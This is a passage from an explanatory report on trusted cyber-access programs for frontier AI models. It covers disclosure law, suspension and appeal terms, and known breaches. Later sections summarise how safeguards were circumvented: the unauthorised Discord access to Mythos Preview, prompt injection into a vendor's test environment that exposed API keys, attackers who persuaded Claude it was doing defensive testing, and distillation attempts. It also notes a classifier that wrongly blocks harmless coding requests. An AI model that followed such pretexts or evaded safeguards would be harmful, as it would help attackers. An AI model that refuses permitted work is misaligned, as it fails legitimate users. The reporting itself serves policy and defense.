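| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
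| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws. Human review was the bottleneck before patching, and Anthropic had not reported many confirmed flaws because it lacked the capacity. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went directly to maintainers. The outside firms had not checked these, so some may be false alarms.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported only 217 fixes, 15 more than in early September. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. Anthropic's own count was 629, and Cornelißen attributed the difference to its broader criterion, which includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. The larger number is the better measure of repairs, but neither makes sense as a share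 of the 37,966 candidates, because a candidate can be any crash or suspicion that a model produced.

VulnCheck also noted that duplicates in the ledger had risen from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise suggests that Anthropic had been overcounting. Its total of reported flaws fell between October and November when it removed the duplicates. VulnCheck took the rise as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but the number of duplicates does not show how often outsiders rediscover a flaw.

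The complaint about maintainers' workload has better support. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities and six were low-severity ones (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*), but somebody had to read every report. One project is a small sample, and curl is unusually well tested.

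These totals leave out most of what participants find. Anthropic says Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June, but partners that fix their own software do not have to list the flaws in the ledger, so outsiders cannot calculate how many of them have been patched.

The backlog is a good reason not to make participants report every suspected flaw a model identifies, but a weaker reason to have no reporting duty at all. A developer could require participants to report serious flaws that a person has confirmed, except those that a client's contract prevents them from disclosing. This would add far fewer reports and cover the flaws that matter most.

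### Laws that apply whatever the contract says

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on products with digital components, requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of such exploitation must notify a national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, both counted from when it became aware. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

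An authorized test does not trigger this reporting deadline, because the Act defines active exploitation as a malicious actor's use of a flaw without the system owner's permission. A participant that merely discovers a flaw in a supplier's product therefore has no duty to notify the EU authorities, although it may do so voluntarily. A software company that uses Daybreak on its own product is the manufacturer, so if its team finds a flaw and then sees signs of a real attack, it has 24 hours to notify the authorities.

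From 11 December 2027, the Act will also require manufacturers that find a flaw in a component of their products to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. For example, a company that finds a flaw in an open-source library inside its accounting software will have to tell the library's maintainers. Participants that are manufacturers will therefore have a reporting duty that the AI developers' public terms do not include.

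China's rules require earlier reporting to the state. Since 1 September 2021, providers of network products in China have had to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The ministry may therefore learn of a flaw well before a patch exists. Critics abroad worry that Chinese intelligence services could use this information, though a government can also use it to protect its own networks.

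The regulations encourage independent researchers to report flaws to the product's provider, but generally bar them from publishing before there is a fix. Researchers also may not give unpublished details to organizations abroad, other than the provider. A multinational company's testers in China could arguably break this rule, even before reporting a flaw, by pasting its unpublished details into a model hosted in the United States, where the developer may store them. The company should get local legal advice before allowing this.

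### Example: a flaw in a hospital's file-transfer software

Suppose a hospital's red team has Daybreak Red and Red Team Access. In January 2027 the team tests an isolated copy of the hospital's file-transfer software, as the contract with the European supplier allows, and finds that an outsider could read every stored file. The hospital voluntarily follows Anthropic's new deadlines. The supplier replies to the hospital's report after three days, but criminals find the same flaw before the patch is ready.

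| Date in 2027 | What happens | Who is told | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The red team confirms the flaw | The hospital's IT staff, who restrict access to the server | Good practice |
| 12 January | The hospital proposes publication on 11 February | The supplier | Good practice, or the purchase contract |
| By 14 January | The supplier reports the flaw, if China's rules cover it | China's industry ministry | Chinese law |
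| 21 January, 09:00 | The supplier gets reliable evidence of attacks | The supplier's customers, with advice on protecting themselves | EU law |
| By 22 January, 09:00 | The supplier sends an early warning | The national response team and ENISA | EU law |
| By 24 January, 09:00 | The supplier sends a fuller notification | The same authorities | EU law |
| 27 January | The supplier releases a patch | Customers and the public | Coordinated disclosure |
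| By 10 February | The supplier sends its final report | The same authorities | EU law |
| 26 February | The hospital publishes the full details | The public | 30 days after the patch |

The patch arrives six days after the supplier learns of the attacks, within the seven days that Anthropic would allow. In the meantime, the hospital can tell other hospitals to block outside access to the software, without explaining how to exploit it. If there had been no attacks, the supplier would not have had to report anything to the EU authorities and could have asked the hospital for a 14-day extension, until 25 February. If the supplier had never replied, the hospital would have gone to an outside coordinator on 27 January.

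The table omits OpenAI and Anthropic because their public terms do not require the hospital to tell them about the flaw. But if the hospital discovers on 20 January that one of its testers has used the Daybreak key to try the exploit on another hospital's server, it must notify OpenAI immediately. It should also warn the other hospital.

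## When access can be suspended or withdrawn, and what a participant can do

A participant can lose access because it broke a rule, because its setup no longer meets a requirement, or because the developer changed the program. The developer may suspend access temporarily, narrow what the participant may do, or withdraw access permanently. OpenAI and Anthropic reserve wide discretion over all of these, and neither publishes an appeal procedure for organizations that lose program access.

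### Grounds for losing access

The table draws on OpenAI's August 2026 addendum, both companies' help pages and their general terms.

| Ground | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| False or outdated application details | Material breach of the addendum and the main agreement | No specific penalty in the public documents |
| Forbidden use | Ground for suspension or termination | Ground for narrowing or withdrawal |
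| Unapproved service to customers | Outside the permitted use of Daybreak | Named ground for removal |
| Failed security controls | Individuals can lose their approval | The workspace stays inactive until it complies |
| Too many seats | No published seat limit | Every workspace loses CVP access until the count falls |
| Change of program | OpenAI may add conditions or retire a model | Anthropic may change or end the program |
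| Developer's own discretion | Any action OpenAI "deems necessary" | Broad in the service terms, narrower on the CVP page |

Some losses of access are automatic. Anthropic's seat-limit cutoff, for example, happens without anyone judging the company's conduct. According to OpenAI, individuals with Daybreak Blue can lose approval by moving to a plan that doesn't qualify or by removing their last hardware key.

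A participant can also lose access to a model without doing anything wrong. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older security model, from its API on 1 February 2027. It advises customers to move to the most capable cyber model available to them, and some may need to apply for a higher tier to do so.

The developers also have discretion to act for reasons the specific grounds don't cover. The addendum lets OpenAI act "in its sole discretion" to preserve the safety, security and integrity of its services "or its business". Because the clause also protects the business, it could cover bad publicity as well as an attack. OpenAI does not have to show that the participant did anything wrong.

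On its CVP help page, Anthropic says it may "review, narrow, or withdraw" access in its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Its service terms are broader and allow it to suspend, change or end a program, or one customer's access to it, without any violation. The service terms are part of the contract and the help page may not be, so participants should plan around the broader wording.

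Authorized work can also put access at risk if the applicant did not describe it. In its September approval email, Anthropic reserved the right to "revoke or narrow" the loosened safeguards if activity fell outside the approved use cases. A participant that is the victim of an attack may also have its access suspended, because Anthropic's commercial terms, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, allow suspension when Anthropic reasonably believes there is a risk to its services.

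"Sole discretion" still has some legal limits. California law governs OpenAI's standard agreement for most customers outside Europe, and California courts read a duty of good faith into every contract. But they are reluctant to use that duty to override an express right, so a participant would probably need strong evidence of bad faith.

### From a blocked request to legal action

The mildest response is to block a single request. Anthropic may also warn a user, slow or limit their use, or suspend or terminate their access, even if it only suspects a violation. Neither developer has to try the milder steps first.

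OpenAI may instead demand documents, such as the permissions that covered a participant's exploit requests over a given week. Either developer can also narrow a participant's access. For example, Anthropic could withdraw a firm's Red Team Access and leave its Defense Access in place, so the firm could still analyse malware but not develop exploits.

A suspension may affect one person or the whole organization. Under its Services Agreement, OpenAI may ask a customer to suspend a user who has broken the rules, and may suspend the user itself if the customer is slow to act. A company that acts quickly against such a user therefore has a better chance of keeping everyone else's access. OpenAI may suspend the whole organization's access if the law requires it, if the customer violates the agreement or policies, or to deal with a "Security Emergency", which covers any use that could reasonably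 create a security risk or a credible risk of harm.

In the Services Agreement, OpenAI also promises to make reasonable efforts to keep emergency suspensions narrow and to restore access promptly once the customer has fixed the problem. The addendum, which probably takes precedence for Daybreak, contains neither promise.

OpenAI can terminate Daybreak access immediately, but it must give written notice and 30 days to fix the problem before it can end the main agreement for a material breach. A firm whose application answers are out of date could lose Daybreak access the day OpenAI finds out and still have 30 days to fix the problem and keep its ordinary account.

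The last step is legal action, for which OpenAI reserves "all legal and equitable remedies", including damages and court orders. Under the Services Agreement, most disputes go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge. Either side may still ask a court to stop unauthorized use or abuse of the services, which helps OpenAI against an abuser but does little for a participant that wants its access back.

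### Refunds, indemnity and liability

Under the addendum, OpenAI can suspend or terminate Daybreak access "without refund". OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* also let it suspend or terminate a customer's balance of prepaid credits, within the limits of the law.

Suppose a testing firm has committed to spend $600,000 with OpenAI over its first year and has paid $150,000 when it loses access to Daybreak. If the main agreement continues, the firm still owes the remaining $450,000, although it can spend the money on ordinary models. If OpenAI terminates the main agreement because the firm failed to fix a breach, the unpaid $450,000 becomes due immediately.

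The firm must cover third-party claims over misused credentials, along with OpenAI's legal fees for those claims. This indemnity exempts government bodies that the law prohibits from agreeing to it.

The addendum also removes the limits on the customer's liability. The Services Agreement normally caps each side's liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, which is $150,000 here. The May 2025 version already excluded indemnities from that cap, so the change matters most for OpenAI's own losses. The firm could now owe more than $150,000 for losses such as the cost of investigating a breach.

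OpenAI's own liability remains limited, so if it wrongly cut the firm off, the firm could generally recover no more than $150,000 and could not claim lost profits, except in cases such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The firm would first have to show that OpenAI had no right to cut it off, which the discretion clause makes difficult. Before signing, a firm should ask its insurer whether its policy covers uncapped contractual liability.

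Neither Anthropic's CVP page nor section G of its service terms contains an indemnity or liability clause specific to the program, though the terms in the Verification Portal may. Anthropic limits its liability for beta or preview services to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less.

US federal agencies have better terms. Under an agreement the General Services Administration approved on 30 April 2026, OpenAI may suspend service only if the law requires it or to deal with a Security Emergency, and only for as long as reasonably necessary. OpenAI must keep performing the contract during a dispute and give a proportionate refund if it discontinues a service. The agreement also removes the customer's indemnity. Federal contracting law explains some of these changes, and the GTAC terms could still add restrictions, but a large private customer could reasonably ask for similar wording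 in its order form.

### Appeals, reapplication and support

The right remedy depends on why access stopped. An administrator can often fix a wrong setting. OpenAI advises organizations to pause testing on the affected setup, correct it and then check that access works. If the organization's eligibility is wrong or a control is missing, it should write to its OpenAI account team and include any deadline.

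Support staff cannot overturn a Daybreak verification decision or explain the checks behind it. After the mistaken removals of August 2026, some users in the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* reported that three failed attempts to verify again had locked them out of verification. Anyone who gets an unexplained failure should therefore contact Support before trying again.

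Users whose accounts OpenAI has deactivated can appeal through the link in the email they received, or through a web form if they cannot open it. According to OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account?*, they should include their user and organization IDs, relevant context, the dates of any suspected compromise and what they have done about it. OpenAI does not state whether an organization that has lost only Daybreak can use this process, so such an organization should follow the instructions in its notice and copy in its account team.

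A participant may get only one appeal. In the forum post *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a cybersecurity recruiter who had pasted candidates' résumés into ChatGPT reported that an appeal received a form rejection ruling out any more. The post gives only the recruiter's side and concerns an ordinary account, but it is a good reason to gather the evidence before appealing.

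Anthropic's published appeal route has become less clear. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* had an "Appeals" section with a form for applicants who had been wrongly declined and approved users who had been wrongly blocked. The current CVP page has no such section. Applicants who are not approved can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic does not specify whether participants whose access it has withdrawn can also reapply.

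Appeals seem to succeed rarely, judging by Anthropic's general figures. From July to December 2025, before the CVP existed, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, or roughly 3% of appeals. The rate may be low because most of the bans were correct or because reviewers were reluctant to change decisions. Vetted security firms might do better, since they can usually prove who they are and what they were doing.

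A business customer can also bring a contract claim against OpenAI. It must first complete an informal dispute form, and either side can start arbitration if they have not settled within 60 days. This process may help a firm recover money, but it is too slow to restore access in time for most security tests.

Neither developer's public program terms guarantee a minimum notice period, a statement of reasons, a deadline for deciding an appeal or an independent review. They also don't provide for temporary access during a review. Anthropic's private program terms may contain some of these protections.

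### Immediate discretion or due process

The case for letting a developer suspend access immediately, at its own discretion, is strongest when someone has stolen a key. With safeguards loosened, a thief could produce a working exploit in minutes, and the developer cannot take it back. Advance notice would give the thief time to collect more exploits. Giving detailed reasons for a suspension could also teach a dishonest participant how to avoid detection next time.

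The case for due process is that many flags are false and that a wrongful suspension can hurt people who had no part in the dispute. Suppose criminals encrypt a hospital's files and the hospital's responders use Daybreak Blue to analyse the malware. Because the responders' prompts contain malicious code, they may look like an attacker's. If OpenAI suspends the responders' access, the hospital loses that help during the attack, while the criminals can keep using the tools they already have.

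Security leaders made a similar argument in June 2026, when Anthropic disabled two models in response to a US government order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported their view that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cyber and technology sectors. The order affected everyone, so it is weaker evidence about suspending one suspect, but the reaction shows that customers had come to rely on the models.

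These arguments apply to different stages. The danger of a stolen key justifies suspending access immediately. Once the key no longer works, the developer has less reason to refuse an explanation or a review before withdrawing access permanently. It could disclose the general category of the problem without revealing how it was detected, and have someone who did not make the original decision check the evidence.

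A fair procedure could also include a staffed emergency contact and a short deadline for reviewing suspensions during a live incident. The developer might restore access for one named responder on one project and monitor how it is used. This would cost money and would sometimes help a convincing liar, but the limited access would reduce the damage that person could do.

### Example: a firm loses access on day three

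Suppose a testing firm has Anthropic's Red Team Access and approval to serve clients through a managed service. It is testing an insurer's claims portal from Monday 1 March to Friday 12 March 2027. At 10:20 on Wednesday 3 March, its AI agent stops partway through a job and nobody on the team can use the loosened safeguards.

The firm should act in this order:

1. **Make the portal safe.** A tester closes the agent's open sessions, stops any running tools and removes test accounts and files that could let someone else in.
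2. **Look for a simple cause.** An administrator checks the seat count, the workspace's security status, recent changes to user roles and any email from Anthropic. If a new administrator took the firm from 75 seats to 76, removing that person's role could restore access the same day.
3. **Check for theft.** The firm reviews recent logins and disables any credential it does not recognize.
4. **Save the records.** Someone copies the prompts, outputs and agent commands to the firm's own storage, in case the wider account goes too.
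5. **Tell the insurer.** The firm explains the interruption and reports any critical flaw it has already confirmed.
6. **Contact Anthropic.** The firm follows the instructions in the notice, or writes to its account team or Support if there is no notice.

Nobody should continue the test through a colleague's personal account. Anthropic prohibits using another account to get around a ban, so doing so could turn a mistake into a real violation.

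The firm's first message should be short enough for a reviewer to read quickly and include:

- the organization ID, the workspace, the exact error, the time with its time zone and the request ID
- Anthropic's approval of the managed service
- a redacted page of the insurer's permission, showing the dates, the permitted techniques and who signed it
- logs that match the disputed requests to the authorized portal
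- the result of the theft check and anything the firm has fixed
- the test's end date and a limited request, such as restoring one workspace for four named testers until 12 March

The message should leave out passwords and details of unfixed flaws. If Anthropic has not given a reason, the firm can send the logs from the hours before the cutoff and ask which activity caused concern.

Reapplying would not restore access in time for the test. Even if Anthropic allowed it, the firm could not reapply until 10 March, the eighth working day. If the review took two weeks, a decision would come around 24 March, twelve days after the test was due to end.

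The firm therefore needs to arrange a fallback before the test. Claude with its standard safeguards could still help review code and write the report, unless Anthropic had suspended the whole account. For exploit work, the firm could use a second developer's program, but only if that program had already approved it for client work and the insurer had agreed to share its data with that developer. A model running on the firm's own machines would not depend on a developer's account decisions, but it might be less capable.

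IANS Research's *Anthropic Shuts Off Access to Flagship AI Models After U.S. Order* (2026) warned that access to these models can change suddenly. Human testers should be able to continue without them, using conventional tools and the notes that the agent saves each day outside the developer's service. With seven full working days left, they could test the login and payment functions first and leave lower-risk pages for later. The client contract should allow an extension without penalty, or the firm might have to choose between missing its deadline and delivering an incomplete test.

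## Known removals, breaches and abuse cases

Public reports from 2026 describe one case in which outsiders gained access to a restricted model and several in which approved users lost access. No developer publicly accused an approved participant of using a model for an attack in any of these cases.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Type of case | Disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | A private Discord group started using Claude Mythos Preview | Access by outsiders | How Anthropic's investigation ended |
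| Early June | Anthropic removed SK Telecom from Project Glasswing at the White House's request | Removal for another reason | Whether the company's links to China posed a risk |
| 12 June | Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone after a US government order | Removal for another reason | What the government told Anthropic beforehand, and its full motive |
| August | OpenAI removed some Daybreak Blue users while correcting a verification fault | Removal for another reason | How many users lost access |

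### The Discord group that reached Mythos Preview

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a small group outside the program started using the model. The group's members gather information about unreleased AI models on a private Discord channel. Bloomberg reported the breach on 21 April, after the group provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

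The group apparently had help from someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. It also guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) traced the group's knowledge of this pattern to information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. An address alone does not normally get anyone past a login, so the worker's access probably mattered more than the guess.

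Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or anything else beyond that environment. The group's motive is less certain. Its members described themselves as curious, and Bloomberg reported that they had not used the model for cyberattacks. But they had been using it regularly for two weeks and still had access when the story appeared.

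Anthropic does not seem to have published an outcome of the investigation. In late April, the trade site VKTR reported that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether the group had lost access, or whether they had used the model's offensive capabilities. Harris (2026), in *Anthropic investigation opened after Mythos accessed by Discord group*, still described the investigation as open on 27 May.

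This was access by outsiders, because the contractor worked for an Anthropic supplier and no report has implicated a Glasswing member. The security controls Anthropic now requires of CVP participants would not have stopped it unless Anthropic also required them of its own vendors. Monitoring may not have helped much either. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests it may have learned of the access from journalists. A system that looks for harmful requests has little to detect if intruders ask harmless questions.

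David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the participating companies probably had access. He was right that each additional user increases the risk. He also argued that if a Discord group had got in, China must have done so already, but the article cites no evidence for that.

### SK Telecom's removal from Project Glasswing

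SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, was among the roughly 150 organizations that Anthropic added to Glasswing in early June. Shortly afterwards, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke the carrier's access over alleged ties to China, and Anthropic complied immediately. This account comes from Wired, as summarized in Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. The removal came days before the 12 June order, but Tom's Hardware gives no exact date.

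SK Telecom told a Korean newspaper that it had no ties to China and that the anonymous claims lacked verified facts. Its filings show small ties. It earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there. Its 2025 filing with US regulators listed an investment of about $17 million in UNISK, a joint venture it formed in 2004 with the state-owned carrier China Unicom. It also owned about 6.6% of China Unicom until it sold the stake in 2009.

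The security concern was reportedly about the parent company, SK Group, whose affiliates have extensive interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. This does not fully explain the removal, because SK hynix, a chipmaker in the same group, received Mythos access in the same expansion, and Tom's Hardware mentions no request to remove it. The government may have had information about the carrier in particular, or may consider telephone networks more sensitive, but it has not publicly given either reason.

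Neither Tom's Hardware nor The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* reports any claim that SK Telecom misused the model. Anthropic continued to work with SK Telecom and named it among its local partners when it opened an office in Seoul on 17 June.

Following the rules would not have protected SK Telecom. A participant with a foreign parent, a joint venture or a large foreign investor could face the same request, and would have little ground to object because the developers have broad discretion.

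### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was initially available only through Glasswing. On 12 June, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic.

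Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order that led to the suspension as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

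#### When it happened

The main accounts agree on most of the timing. The table combines Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's later post on the models' return, and Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). Times are US Eastern.

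| Date and time | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June, evening | Amazon contacts administration officials about Fable 5 | Sources who spoke to Axios |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model | A US official |
| 12 June, 1:00 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | A source at Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the directive | Anthropic |
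| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 | Axios |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department allows some organizations to use Mythos 5 again | Wingrove and Metz |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | Anthropic |

Axios reported that the directive arrived at about 5:30 p.m., close to Anthropic's 5:21. Reports also differ on how long the shutdown lasted. Fortune (2026) said two weeks, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* said roughly three. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days. Two weeks better describes the outage for the organizations that received permission to use Mythos 5 on 26 June, although Anthropic still had to reconnect them.

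It is less clear what the government told Anthropic before the directive. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the government had not previously told the company of any national security threat.

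Both accounts could be partly true. Officials may have spent the morning discussing what Anthropic saw as a minor technical flaw and not called it a national security threat until 1 p.m. Either way, Anthropic did not take the models down within the 90 minutes. It said the directive gave no specific details of the concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence.

#### Why the government acted

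Amazon had told officials that its researchers could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards. This warning was probably the immediate cause of the directive, because the directive followed within a day and Anthropic's response included a stronger classifier. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

It is less clear whether suspicions about China contributed. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's method, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with it. In September, Anthropic reported finding no malicious cyber activity on either model family. That counts against the suspicion, although Anthropic has an interest in finding none and could have missed something.

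The removal of SK Telecom may also have mattered. The Decoder interprets Wired's reporting to mean that the carrier's access and the safeguard problem together led the White House to lose confidence in Anthropic. Tom's Hardware attributes the export controls to a separate dispute and notes that nobody had threatened such controls when Anthropic removed SK Telecom. The two accounts are compatible if the SK Telecom episode made officials less willing to trust Anthropic's assurances about the safeguards.

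Some critics suspected a political motive, which the public evidence neither confirms nor rules out. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and in March the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the directive targeted Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

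The evidence is stronger that the order was out of proportion to the flaw. Anthropic tested less capable models that were already available and found that they could do what Amazon had reported. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with its contents. Anthropic had shared the report with her, but she had enough relevant experience to judge the findings herself. A source familiar with the government's thinking answered that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

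#### Who kept Mythos Preview

The shutdown affected Glasswing members differently. The industrial security firm Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco kept access to Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The EU agency ENISA had an invitation to join Glasswing before the directive but then learned that it would not get access.

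In its launch post, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as an upgrade from the older Mythos Preview for Glasswing members, so an organization could lose Mythos 5 and still have Mythos Preview. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and said its other models were unaffected. This explains how Dragos and Cisco could continue.

Anthropic's refusal to give ENISA access is harder to explain. The Next Web attributes the difference in treatment to the export directive, since Dragos and Cisco are American and ENISA is not. But if the directive covered only the newer models, it did not require Anthropic to deny ENISA the older one. The directive also concerned the nationality of individuals rather than the home country of companies, and Dragos and Cisco could have had foreign employees using Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have planned to give ENISA Mythos 5, or it may have avoided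 adding foreign members during the negotiations. The company did not explain its criteria.

#### How access returned

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that Mythos 5 could go to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic described them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and later specified that they were US organizations. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic was still working with it to restore Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. According to an update on 1 July, access to both models was back, but the update did not give the date each foreign partner regained Mythos 5.

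The Next Web reported that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic listed four:

- It will give designated government partners earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, and assign staff to help test them.
- It will notify the government quickly of significant safeguard failures and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publication.
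- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for developers of frontier models.

Anthropic also trained a stricter classifier for Fable 5, but it blocks harmless coding requests more often. Some of the commitments extend work that Anthropic was already doing with the government, and its post does not include a signed agreement, so it is unclear which commitments the government required as a condition for lifting the controls.

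The government also influenced access to OpenAI's models. Wingrove and Metz reported that OpenAI, at the administration's request, would first release a preview of GPT-5.6 to selected, government-approved partners. A participant in either company's program may therefore need approval from both the government and the developer when a new model comes out.

Greenberg Traurig advises companies to identify every internal tool that could call a restricted model and which foreign employees or contractors can use it, directly or indirectly. These tools include automated systems, since a code-checking tool might keep sending requests to the model after staff have stopped using it. The firm also recommends recording when access stopped and which model replaced it. A security team could identify these tools and users before another order arrives, because sorting through dozens of them in a few hours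 would be difficult.

### Whether vetted participants have abused their access

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report and its study of banned accounts disclose no case of abuse by a vetted participant. Neither indicates whether Anthropic had approved any of the offenders for a trusted access program, so an undisclosed case is possible.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the hacking cases, attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. This is encouraging evidence about Glasswing, because its members were using Mythos, but much weaker evidence about the CVP, which loosened safeguards on Opus and Sonnet when it began in April.

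A CVP participant could therefore have been among the offenders. Anthropic does not report that any offender was enrolled or got help by falsely claiming permission for a test. Attackers did make a false claim of that kind in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, persuading Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. But they deceived the model rather than application reviewers, and the CVP did not yet exist.

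#### Offenders with security credentials

Some of the offenders had experience that might look good on an application for trusted access. One group, probably based in Hunan, China, included two computer science and communications students. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another. The group used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products and tested its exploits in its own lab, much as an honest researcher would. It also targeted about fifty organizations and broke into some. Anthropic does not offer its services in China, so the group could not have applied openly from there.

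Another attacker was a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, a record of paid bug reports shows that someone can find flaws but is weak evidence of honesty, because a person who reports some flaws may exploit others.

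#### Attempts to get in through vendors and stolen keys

Anthropic reports that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programs. It does not name any program they targeted or describe a successful attempt through one.

Its most detailed example involves a Russian-speaking criminal whom it calls GTG-50020. The attacker planted malicious instructions in a vendor's automated testing environment, which exposed the vendor's API keys for several AI providers. Using similar methods, the attacker targeted about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but more than a dozen approaches all failed. The Discord group had succeeded in April with a seemingly much simpler method, probably because it had help from someone who already had access.

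Stolen keys were a more common route to the ordinary models. ShinyHunters affiliates used one company's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties and related groups, and mixed the campaign's traffic with the key owners' own. Anthropic notes that such activity appears to come from the legitimate customer.

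Stolen keys make cases harder to classify. If a thief used a CVP participant's key, the developer would first see what looked like abuse by an approved user, and only an investigation could show that an outsider was responsible. Anthropic does not say whether any of the stolen keys belonged to CVP participants, but it says attackers took them from customers' systems, not its own.

#### The exception involving Fable

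Anthropic states that none of the misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos, with one exception concerning distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic also describes Chinese companies using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities on a large scale.

The case appears to involve Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai. Zhipu wanted to copy the hacking skills of leading US models and first targeted Fable. It gave up on Fable after the model's safeguards degraded its attempts, then switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because it considered their safeguards weaker. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

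Zhipu's attempt was misuse by an outsider. Anthropic does not describe Zhipu as a vetted participant, and in a related campaign Zhipu rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts. The case suggests why someone might lie to get into a trusted access program, since an approved account with fewer blocks could provide the answers Fable withheld.

A case outside cybersecurity comes closer to abuse of a special customer arrangement. A platform serving biology researchers in countries where Anthropic does not operate routed their requests through US infrastructure and used a zero data retention service to hide the contents. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that had zero retention. The case did not involve the CVP, but it shows that people will exploit a privacy arrangement and that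 a ban may not keep them out for long.

#### The study of 832 banned accounts

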